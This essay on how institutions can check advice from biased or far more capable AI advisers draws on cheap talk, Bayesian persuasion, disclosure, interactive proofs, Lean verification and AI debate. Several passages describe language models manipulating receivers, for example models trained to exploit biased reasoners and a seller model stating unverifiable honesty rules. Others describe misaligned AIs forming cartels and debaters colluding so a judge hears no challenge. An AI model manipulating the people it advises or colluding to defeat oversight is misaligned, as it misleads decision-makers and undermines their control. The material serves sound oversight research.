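In Crawford and Sobel's model, a message such as "high" affects the council's decision only because the council knows when the engineer would send it. If the engineer sends forty pages arguing for 0.95, the council should treat them just as it would treat the word "high" and spend 0.733, however convincing they are.

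People find it difficult to judge how much to discount a message because of the sender's incentives. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites experiments in which receivers trusted messages too much even though they knew those incentives. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes, in its review of the evidence, that receivers can also discount information too much. A superhuman adviser would probably be better than the engineer at exploiting either mistake, and might use arguments that the council had never learned to discount.

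A form with three boxes would help here. If the council is right about the bias, it loses nothing useful by replacing the forty pages with the form, because it could not have believed more than the form can convey. The form also protects councillors who would have found the forty pages persuasive. The council can use its estimate of the bias to decide how narrow to make the channel, and the narrow channel then makes it easier to stay distrustful. Without a good estimate, however, it doesn't know how many boxes the form should have.

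Language models have so far generally reported the true value plus their bias, instead of naming a rough range as the theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the engineer's role, with biases of up to 0.12. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the true value plus the bias. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

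When told how many ranges the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other four models almost never did. None of the reasoning models adopted the equilibrium without that hint.

The results do not show that the models are honest. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that vagueness would not have benefited the models in their experiment. The receiver was a statistical program that had learned from pairs of messages and true values, so it could subtract the exaggeration. A council that can never check the engineer's claims has no such pairs to learn from. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about advisers whose claims cannot be checked, though it suggests that institutions should collect true values wherever they can.

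### The cost of not listening

A receiver's last defence is to ignore the adviser and act on what it already knows. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares this to walking away from a negotiation, because it removes the adviser's advantage whatever the adviser wants. The defence is only as good as the decisions the receiver would make alone. If the council would otherwise have to guess, ignoring a slightly biased engineer raises its error from 0.016 to 0.083. The loss from refusing a superintelligence's advice could be far larger, particularly for an institution that had come to depend on it. *Strategic information transmission and stochastic orders* (Szalay, 2012) shows that, under certain conditions, a better-informed adviser leads the receiver to choose actions that are more spread out, which means the decision depends more on what the adviser says.

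The council might even do better by letting the engineer decide. The engineer would always spend 0.05 too much, but the council's error would be only 0.0025, less than a sixth of its error when it takes advice and decides for itself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found that a principal prefers to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to its own uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Aghion and Tirole's principal kept her formal authority, but here a sensible institution would give that up too. It would then lack even the limited protection of the three words if it had misjudged the adviser's aims.

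The council need not hand over the whole decision. Wolitzky explains that its best rule would let the engineer choose any amount up to 0.95, which prevents the worst overspending. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, finds that sharing control with the adviser makes reports more informative when the activities are complements and less informative when they are substitutes.

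Changing what the adviser knows can reverse Dessein's result. *Informational control and organizational design* shows that a principal may do better to keep the decision and limit how precise the expert's information is. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert who chooses what to learn. An expert who makes the decision learns only what serves their own aims, but one who has to persuade the principal may learn things that are equally useful to both. The principal then does better to keep the decision and take advice.

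The council could also improve its own knowledge. If its staff could narrow the right share to a range 0.15 wide, its error without any advice would be 0.0019, which is lower than the error from letting the engineer decide. The engineer's bias would then be a third of that range, so nothing the engineer said about the right share would be believable, and the council would lose nothing by ignoring it.

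## An adviser who chooses which evidence to show

The council could not check anything its engineer said about flood defences. Many advisers, though, hold evidence that they can withhold but not forge, such as a signed laboratory report or a bridge's inspection record. Any evidence such an adviser shows is true, so the adviser can mislead the council only by leaving evidence out. Under some conditions, the council won't be misled by omissions either.

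### What silence gives away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) independently showed that a seller who cannot lie may end up telling the whole truth. In Grossman's example, a seller has a closed box holding between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may state it, say something vague or say nothing. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers reason that a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more, so the box must hold exactly six. Buyers likewise take a blank label to mean an empty box. A seller who expects this reasoning does best by stating the exact number.

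Suppose buyers assumed that an unlabeled box held 50 apples, the average. Every seller with more than 50 would then state the number, so unlabeled boxes would hold only 25 on average. Sellers with more than 25 would then state theirs too, and this would continue until only empty boxes were unlabeled.

The argument assumes that buyers need no time or money to verify a statement and that the seller needs almost none to make it. Grossman notes that a doctor who wanted to explain a contribution to ulcer research might first have to give the patient four years of medical training. A narrow channel causes the same problem because it gives the adviser a good excuse for leaving things out, so the council can no longer assume that omitted information is bad news.

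Buyers who cannot verify a product's quality may still be able to see whether it breaks down. Grossman argues that they should then be suspicious of any seller who offers less than a full warranty. An institution can use this method with a contractor, who has money to lose. It is less clear what an AI could offer as a warranty.

### When nobody knows what the adviser knows

Buyers must also know that the seller has counted the apples. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that a sender can hide bad news if senders sometimes have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none.

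Suppose a dam's safety score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the adviser wants the council to think it is high. The adviser has a test result with probability p. The council reads silence as some average score t, so an adviser with a result shows it only if it is above t. For the council's reading to be right on average, t must be

t = 100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Chance that the adviser has a result | Adviser hides scores below | Silences that hide a bad result |
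|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% |
| 96% | 17 | 80% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

Even a 1% chance that the adviser has nothing to show lets it hide the worst scores. The council's estimates are correct on average in all of these cases, but only because it knows p. If it believes that the adviser has a result half the time, and the true figure is 99%, it will estimate a score of 41 when the adviser is silent, while the true average in those cases is 21.

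A council dealing with a far more capable adviser would probably make this kind of error, because it could not tell what the adviser was able to find out. It also might not know how many trials the adviser had run. If a useless treatment has a 5% chance of passing any one trial, an adviser who runs 20 trials has a 64% chance of getting at least one success to show.

An institution can require advisers to register every test before they run it, so that a missing result is visible. METR's right to disclose what Anthropic had redacted served a similar purpose. However, an adviser who must report every result may prefer not to test, or may choose tests likely to give convenient results.

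### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a sender can gain just by choosing the tests. In its example, the law requires a prosecutor to report the full outcome of an investigation, but the prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so he convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

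Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions for the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does better with a flawed one that flags every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, so the judge convicts | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Cleared, so the judge acquits | 0 | 40 | 40 |

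The judge knows exactly how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation but still convicts 60 people. Each flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge is right in 70 cases, the same number as without any evidence.

No investigation could produce more than 60 convictions. The judge's estimates of the probability of guilt after reading the reports must average 30%, the same as before. If the judge convicts a share c of defendants, at least half of those convicted must be guilty, so c/2 cannot exceed 0.3 and c cannot exceed 0.6.

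A stricter standard of proof would change the result. Suppose the judge still counts both mistakes equally, but a written rule forbids conviction unless guilt is at least 90% likely. The prosecutor can then secure at most 0.3/0.9, or about 33 convictions in 100 cases, and needs a much better investigation to get them. The judge is now right about 97% of the time. Keeping the rule means acquitting someone who is 80% likely to be guilty, which may be easier for an institution than for a person. If no available test can raise the probability of guilt to 90%, the court convicts nobody.

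### When the rule binds only some of the time

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot distort or conceal the result of an investigation. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a sender whose official reporting rule applies only some of the time. The rest of the time, the sender chooses what the report says, and the receiver cannot tell whether a given report followed the rule.

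Suppose the prosecutor's laboratory follows its official procedure in 80% of cases and flags whomever the prosecutor likes in the rest. The prosecutor can compensate by having the official procedure flag only two sevenths of innocent defendants. There are again 60 convictions, and the judge is again right 70% of the time. This adjustment works as long as the laboratory follows its official procedure in at least four sevenths of cases, or about 57%. Below that, the judge ignores every flag and the prosecutor gets no convictions.

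The judge has to know how independent the laboratory is. If the judge believes it is 80% independent but the true figure is 50%, convictions rise to 75 and the judge is right only 55% of the time, which is worse than ignoring the evidence. A more basic difficulty is that a receiver must be able to list the possible states of the world before assigning them probabilities. The economist Tadepalli writes in *Bayesian persuasion*, a forum post about persuasive AI, that listing them may be practically impossible in most real cases.

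### How narrow must the channel be?

Each of the prosecutor's reports carries only one bit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender in their model never needs to do more than recommend an action, so adding detail to a report would not help the prosecutor persuade a perfectly rational judge. If two different reports both lead the judge to convict, the prosecutor can replace them with a single report. The judge's belief after reading it lies between the beliefs that the two original reports would have produced, and a judge who would convict at both of those beliefs would also convict at any belief between them.

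A sender may gain less if it has fewer possible messages than the receiver has possible actions. Aybas and Turkel study this case in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019). Suppose patients have one of three equally common diseases, each with its own drug, and a doctor prescribes a drug only when at least 80% sure of the disease. One company makes all three drugs and wants to sell as many as possible. With three messages, it can tell the doctor which disease each patient has, and every patient gets the right drug. With two, it can sell to at most 42% of patients. The limit cuts the company's sales by more than half, but it also leaves most patients untreated. Aybas and Turkel find that in other cases the receiver does better with fewer messages.

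A sender who handles many cases together needs less than one bit for each. Le Treust and Tomala, in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2017), work out what such a sender can achieve in the long run over a channel of a given capacity. To apply their approach to the prosecutor, measure the judge's uncertainty in bits. A defendant who is guilty with probability q leaves an uncertainty of

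H(q) = −q log2(q) − (1 − q) log2(1 − q)

The judge's uncertainty about a defendant's guilt is 0.88 bits at the start, when the probability of guilt, q, is 0.3. After the investigation, it is one bit for each of the 60% of defendants who are flagged and zero for the rest, which averages 0.60 bits. The prosecutor therefore has to convey only the difference, 0.28 bits per defendant.

| Bits per defendant | Highest conviction rate |
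|---|---|
| 0.28 or more | 60% |
| 0.1 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 7% |
| 0 | 0% |

So a court that allowed the prosecutor one bit for every ten defendants would still convict 42% of them. The judge would be right 70% of the time in every row. A narrower channel would prevent some wrongful convictions but add an equal number of wrongful acquittals.

### How much a receiver can gain from many answers

An AI usually advises on more than one matter at a time, which could leave it less room to manipulate each. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models the state of the world as a string of n bits. A human guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI sees the whole string and scores a point for each bit the human guesses to be 1. For example, a licensing office could treat each application as one bit, with 1 meaning safe, and take advice from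 an AI that wants as many approvals as possible. As in the prosecutor's case, the AI commits to a rule for what it will reveal, and the human knows the rule.

Let R0 be the human's expected score without the AI. Yachbes and Tardos prove that if the AI uses a rule that is best for itself, the human's expected score is at most

(n + R0) / 2

This is halfway between the human's unaided score and a perfect score. An office that would get seven out of ten applications right on its own can expect at most 8.5 with the AI's help. Because guessing gives at least n/2, the AI can't improve the human's score by more than 50%.

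The proof starts with the bits that are really 0. On each one, the AI gains a point if the human guesses 1, and the human gains a point if the human guesses 0, so every point the AI gains on these bits is one the human loses. Yachbes and Tardos then show that the AI can always secure a fairly large score. It draws a second string at random, with the same probabilities as the real one, and shows the human both without saying which is real. Each is equally likely to be the real one, so the human can reasonably guess 1 wherever either string has a 1. The AI's best rule must do at least this well, which limits the human's score.

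If the bits are independent, the human gains nothing, because the AI can treat each application as the prosecutor treats a defendant. If each application has a 30% chance of being safe, the office approves 60% of them and decides 70% correctly, the same share as if it had rejected everything. If the bits are nearly independent, so that every string is at least 95% as likely as it would be with independent bits, the human gains at most 0.05 points per bit.

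Stronger correlations can force the AI to reveal information that helps the human. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit example in which the human scores 3.1 alone and 3.9 with the AI, an improvement by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26. In one message, the AI tells the human that the string is either 100101 or 100110. This makes the last two bits look equally likely to be 0 or 1, as the AI wants, but it also reveals the first four. The largest possible factor is between 1.26 and 1.5, but Yachbes and Tardos don't determine its exact value.

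These results limit how much the AI can help. They are little use for judging harm, because the model rules it out by assuming that the human is rational and knows the AI's rule. Such a human can always ignore the message, so they never expect to score below R0. A human who misunderstands the rule or reasons badly loses that protection.

### A new reading of old facts

A sender may not need to hide anything from a receiver who reasons imperfectly. In *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), the economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam describe a sender who offers an interpretation of facts that everyone can already see. The receiver adopts the interpretation if it explains those facts better than the receiver's own.

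For example, suppose a contractor has failed on three jobs and then succeeded on two. A ministry that initially considers every success rate equally likely, and assumes that the rate never changes, should expect the next job to succeed with probability 3/7, or 43%. A consultant now suggests that the contractor changed its methods after the third job, so only the last two count. That raises the estimate to 75%. The consultant's story also fits the record better. The chance of this exact sequence is

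constant rate: 1/60

new rate after the third job: 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12

The story makes the record five times as likely, but that isn't surprising, because the consultant chose it after seeing the record. If the ministry had thought beforehand that a change at exactly that point had a 5% chance and no change had a 95% chance, then by Bayes' rule it should put only 21% on the consultant's story. The receiver in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model skips this step and can end up worse off than if it had never listened.

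A narrow channel gives little protection here, since "only the last two jobs count" is six words long. The ministry would do better to ask for the consultant's method before it releases the contractor's record. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that a sender persuades several receivers more effectively with private messages tailored to each. An institution can prevent this by having everyone read the same report.

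Errors in applying Bayes' rule can help or harm the receiver. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, set out several formulas from psychology and economics for how people depart from it. Two of them give these results for the prosecutor, who is assumed to know the judge's habits and to design the investigation around them:

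| How the judge updates | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| By Bayes' rule | 60% | 70% |
| Moves only half as far as Bayes' rule requires | 43% | 87% |
| Gives the 30% starting figure too little weight (exponent of 1/2) | 76% | 54% |

The stubborn judge does better than the rational one because the prosecutor has to supply stronger evidence, as under the written 90% rule. But stubbornness isn't always an advantage. Cheng and colleagues cite a result by De Clippel and Zhang that, for a broad class of updating errors like this one, no way of updating is better than another in every persuasion problem.

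### Language models as senders

Cheng and colleagues turned criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913 into persuasion games between a prosecution and a court. They trained small language models to persuade simulated receivers. Models trained on receivers with various biases changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on rational receivers. The advantage persisted when the receiver was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. A developer could use such simulations to test a model for manipulation, but training a model in them would also make it better at manipulation.

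The number of messages made a large difference in an earlier experiment. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models argue for controversial claims to a small receiver model, which rated its support from 1 to 7. The strongest sender, DeepSeek-R1, raised support by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 over three rounds. The choice of receiver mattered just as much. The same sender moved another small model, Mistral-7B, by 1.48 points with a single message, so limiting an adviser to one message might not prevent a large shift.

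Cheng and You's human participants only judged whether the receiver's reactions were reasonable, so the study did not measure how much people would have changed their own beliefs. The models it used as senders are also well behind the best models of late 2026. The main question about selective evidence is whether the receiver can find out what a sender left out, and the receiver in this study had no way to do so.

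He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, tested what happens when a sender describes its own reporting rule instead of committing to one. A car seller might tell the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, the seller has an 80% chance of lying. The buyer can then work out how much to trust the seller's praise. In tests on 100 scenarios, with other models as the receivers, GPT-5 succeeded 98% of the time when it used this method with explicit calculations, compared with 63% when it made a simple appeal. Fine-tuning on successful examples raised the success rate of a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, from 51% to 95%.

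This result is worrying for anyone relying on Kamenica and Gentzkow's assumptions. Nothing obliges the car seller to be honest 20% of the time, so the stated rule is a claim the buyer can't check, and a sensible buyer should discount it. Yet the receivers mostly accepted it. An institution should base its calculations on a reporting rule only if it can enforce the rule or has measured how often the adviser follows it.

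### Advisers with different biases

A receiver may be able to learn the truth by consulting advisers with different biases. Marco Battaglini showed in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) that two biased experts can reveal everything even when nobody can check their claims, as long as the decision has at least two dimensions and the experts' biases point in different directions. Suppose a council has to set budgets for flood defences and roads. One engineer always wants more for flood defences but has no bias about roads, and another always wants more for roads but has no bias about flood defences. The council can ask the first engineer only about roads and the second only about flood defences, so neither has a reason to lie.

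This method can also work when an engineer exaggerates both budgets. If an engineer wants £2 million too much for flood defences and £1 million too much for roads, the council can ask for the flood budget minus twice the road budget. The two exaggerations cancel out. A second engineer who exaggerates in different proportions can supply the other equation. But if both engineers exaggerate in the same proportions, the council gets the same equation twice and cannot solve for the two budgets.

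Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, extend this idea to a user who talks with several misaligned AIs. They do not require any single AI to share the user's aims, only that some weighted average of the AIs' aims comes close. If U1 to Uk measure how much each AI likes an outcome, and u measures how much the user likes it, there must be non-negative weights w1 to wk, adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

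|w1 U1 + … + wk Uk + c − u| ≤ ε

for every possible action and state of the world. In mathematical terms, the user's aims lie approximately in the convex hull of the AIs' aims. One of their examples is a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each with a drug company as its sponsor. Every AI wants patients to recover but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If all the relevant companies have an AI, these preferences cancel out in the average, which leaves only the patients' interests.

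Collina and colleagues prove three results about the equilibria of this competition:

- If a perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to the best action, the user loses at most 2ε compared with having such an AI.
- If the user reports their beliefs honestly and usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best, they still do nearly as well as possible. This requires that the user's and the AIs' information overlap in a particular way, and it adds further error terms.
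- If the user evaluates all the AIs and then deals only with the best one, the loss compared with a perfectly aligned AI is again at most 2ε, even if no AI could lead the user to the best action.

In the first result, any of the AIs could switch to giving perfectly aligned advice, but in equilibrium none would gain by doing so. By each AI's aims, then, the equilibrium outcome is at least as good as the outcome of perfect advice. The same is true by a weighted average of their aims. Since that average is within ε of the user's own aims, the user cannot be much worse off than with perfect advice.

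The theorem requires the AIs to take each other into account. Collina and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of defendants are guilty, and a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each act as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defence lawyer designs a test that clears every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones. The judge acquits everyone the test clears and is right two thirds of the time, the same as if the judge had convicted everyone without advice. If the two lawyers anticipated each other, the judge would, by the theorem, decide every case correctly.

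Collina and colleagues tested whether such averages exist by writing 100 variations of a prompt for scoring ethical scenarios and comparing the resulting scores with those from the original prompt. The best weighted average had about 52% less error than the best single variation. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was 71% to 75%, although a simple average did worse than the best single variation. In small simulations of the third result, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and adding a second AI usually brought a significant improvement. These experiments support the idea that differently biased scores can average out, but they are weak evidence about powerful AIs, since one model played most of the roles and none of the AIs was trying to deceive anyone.

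A bias that all the AIs share would not average out. If every medical AI overvalued prescribing any drug by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, no choice of weights could remove that bias, and the guarantee would allow a loss of up to 0.3. Copies of one model, or models with similar training, may well share biases. Independent errors do average out, but slowly. With ten possible actions and ten states of the world, Collina and colleagues' formula requires 415 independently trained AIs for a 95% chance of keeping ε within 0.1.

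Their theorems also consider only one AI changing its behaviour at a time, so they do not cover AIs that act together. A cartel would in effect be a single sender, and the condition would have to hold for whatever the cartel wanted as a group. If the drug companies' preferences cancelled out, a cartel of all of them would gain nothing from worse treatment. The danger comes from an aim that the cartel's members share but the user does not, such as selling more drugs overall or keeping doctors dependent on AI.

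The second result would be of little use over a slow channel. With two possible actions and a 5% chance of failure, its worst-case guarantee requires about 10^14 rounds of conversation to bring just one of its error terms down to 0.1. Real conversations might need far fewer. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is highly stylised. It assumes that the AIs find an equilibrium of a very complex game and that the user draws the right conclusions from what the AIs say.

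Competition helps less when the rivals offer interpretations instead of evidence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition pushes rivals towards stories that fit the known facts more closely, and that the receiver then learns less from those facts. If one consultant tells the ministry that only the contractor's last two jobs count, a rival can reply that special circumstances decided how all five turned out. The rival's story fits the record perfectly and returns the ministry to the 50% estimate it had before seeing the record.

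## A weak checker facing a far stronger prover

The ministry's two consultants could keep trading stories about the contractor because neither story could be tested. An interactive proof lets a weak verifier test some claims made by a much stronger prover. The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. The prover has unlimited computing power, while the verifier has very little and assumes that the prover may lie. A good protocol is complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with a small probability.

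Soundness requires less of the receiver than any protection so far, because a verifier with a sound protocol doesn't need to assume anything about what the prover wants. The council, by contrast, had to know its engineer's bias, and the judge had to know how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

### A test that a liar can only guess at

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the verifier the relabelling, which the verifier can check line by line. Proving that no relabelling works is harder. Two graphs with 30 points each have about 2.7 × 10^32 possible relabellings, too many to try one at a time.

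The verifier can instead secretly pick one of the two graphs by coin toss, shuffle its labels at random and show it to the prover, who must say which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even a superintelligence can only guess. A lying prover therefore passes 20 rounds with probability 1/2^20, or about one in a million. Someone who can't tell two wines apart could test a wine taster in the same way, by pouring from one of the two bottles out of sight.

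The verifier already knows the right answer to each of its twenty questions, so the prover's answers cannot steer it the way an oracle's answers can steer a ministry. The worst the prover can do is answer wrongly on purpose, so that the verifier rejects a true claim. The coin must stay secret, though, because a prover that could see the verifier's notes would pass every round even if its claim were false.

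### Checking a total without adding it up

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of questions that a verifier can settle through an interactive proof in a reasonable time, and PSPACE is the set that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Reasonable" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) A weak verifier who asks a prover random questions can therefore check any answer that a computer could find with limited memory, even if finding it would take longer than the age of the universe. For example, a verifier who plays Go badly could become almost certain which player can force a win on a huge board with a limit on the number of moves.

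Shamir built on a method for checking enormous sums, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose an office wants the total of

f(x, y) = 3x + 2y + 5xy

over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 3, 2 and 10, so the total is 15. The office asks the prover to add up over y only, which leaves a formula in x:

f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 11x + 2

This gives 2 when x is 0 and 13 when x is 1, which add up to 15, as the prover claimed. The office then picks a random x, such as 7, for which the formula gives 79. It computes f(7, 0) + f(7, 1) itself and gets 21 + 58, which is also 79.

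A prover who claimed a total of 16 would have to supply a different formula, such as 12x + 2. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random x almost always exposes the lie. At x = 7 the false formula gives 86.

With 20 variables the sum has more than a million terms, but the office needs only 20 rounds and works out f just once, at the end. If it picks each value at random from a billion numbers, a false total has at most a 1 in 50 million chance of passing. The method works because a lie about even one term produces a formula that is wrong at almost every value the office could pick.

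The theorem doesn't limit how much work the prover has to do, which may be enormous. It also applies only to questions stated in exact mathematical form.

### Seventeen million lines

If the prover can write out a complete formal proof, the verifier doesn't need a conversation. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check involves so many steps that people generally leave it to software such as Lean.

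On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

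The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the files without errors, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the result. Lean itself has had a bug that undermined its soundness, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. Using several checkers is sensible because a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in each one to be accepted by all of them.

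Mathematicians know that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true, but most of them cannot yet follow why. Rubinstein's computer check of the Lean files finished without errors and showed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. But the 22 November version of Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the argument, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

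A minister can know it too, because a trusted checker turns a proof that only specialists can follow into what Aghion and Tirole call hard information. In this case, the message's enormous size and the sender's large lead over nearly every reader did not make the message less safe to believe.

### Does the statement say what people meant?

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before the proof appeared, and specialists had vetted the version in Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

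Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counted about 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

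A ministry could make the same mistake. Suppose it asks for a proof that a new benefit formula leaves nobody worse off, but the formal statement compares incomes before tax. The proof may be correct even if thousands of people lose money after tax. If the sender also wrote the formal statement, the sender decided what "worse off" means. The ministry would be safer if it wrote the statement itself before seeing any proof, and asked people with different interests to look for ways the statement could be true and the result still bad.

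Software has a similar gap between what is proved and what is used. Lean's website describes how Amazon's cloud business, AWS, checks Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. Engineers build a model of Cedar in Lean and prove security properties of the model. The proof covers only the model, so they also run the model and the real software on the same inputs and compare the results.

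### When the verifier is a person

Human verifiers get tired and make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for this in its model of a person questioning a single language model. In the paper's example, the language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks a requirement at random and compares the relevant entries with fixed records. Each passed check adds evidence, and the organiser accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. The organiser rejects it if any check fails or time runs out.

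If the schedule has J requirements and at least one conflict, a random check finds a conflict with probability at least 1/J, whatever the language model says. This guarantee can be weak, because a schedule has no equivalent of the way the summing method spreads one false claim everywhere. With 100 requirements and one conflict, the organiser would need 299 random checks for a 95% chance of finding it, and would do better to check all 100 in order. With conflicts in 20 of the 100, 14 random checks are enough.

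Some calculations take less work to check than to do. To test whether one large table of numbers is the product of two others, a person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of 0s and 1s and compare the results. A wrong product passes each test at most half the time, so it passes five independent tests at most once in 32. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which five of these tests meet their error targets, while multiplying out the tables with the same total effort does not. They had to assume how mentally demanding each task is.

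More checks also give a true claim more chances to be wrongly rejected. Suppose each round has a 97% chance that the language model answers adequately and the person checks correctly. The chance of accepting a true claim is then at least 86% (0.97^5) after five rounds, but this lower bound falls to 54% after twenty. An institution that keeps adding checks may refuse most of the good advice it gets.

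Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with a second language model as the verifier and no human participants. The answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The verifier did reject most of the wrong answers that the prover was told to defend.

### Two provers and one judge

Most advice to institutions isn't a theorem or a table of numbers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The AIs are rival senders, like the competing advisers in models of persuasion, but each one's job is to expose the other's mistakes.

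Complexity theory suggests how much debate could help a weak judge. A judge working alone can answer questions in the class P, which a computer can answer in a reasonable time. A judge who reads one written argument can also settle questions in NP, whose answers come with evidence that is quick to check. Irving and colleagues prove that with two perfect debaters and enough rounds, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE.

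One of their examples, counting primes, shows how this works. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. Bob asks her to split the count. She says 15 up to 50, which is true, and 11 from 51 to 100, which is one too many. Bob challenges the second figure, and Alice splits it again. After about seven splits, she is defending a claim about one number, such as "91 is prime". The judge divides 91 by 7, and Alice loses. With numbers up to a billion, the dispute would take 30 splits.

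*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any question a debate can settle, there is a debate in which the judge looks at only a handful of places in the transcript. Doubling the length of the question adds only a fixed number of places to look. This would appeal to an overloaded board because judging would take very little of its time.

Debate works only if Bob is able and willing to find the false half. If the two debaters are copies of one model, or have learned that both do better when neither complains, the judge hears no challenge. In the 2018 theorem, an honest debater may also need unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols for some questions in which an honest debater wins with a reasonable amount of computation, even if the opponent has vastly more.

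### A flaw that nobody can find

Bob may know that Alice is wrong without knowing where her error is. Suppose Alice says that a 300-digit number has no divisor between 2 and its square root. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so a divisor must exist, but the test doesn't find it. Alice splits the range in two and says that neither half contains a divisor. Bob can't tell which half to challenge, and he would have to guess correctly about 500 times in a row to narrow the range to a divisor. Alice may not know where the divisor is either.

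In this case the judge could run Bob's test. The judge has no such shortcut for a thousand-step argument that a reactor design is safe. Letting Alice win whenever Bob fails to point to the error would allow long false arguments to succeed, while letting Bob win just by insisting that there must be an error somewhere would defeat every long argument, including the true ones.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) gives Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, now the estimator, gives each a probability instead of having to pick out the false one. Alice must then choose an estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that smaller claim. If Alice doesn't know where the flaw lies, she can't reliably do better than Bob's estimates, so she no longer gains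 anything from an argument that confuses everyone.

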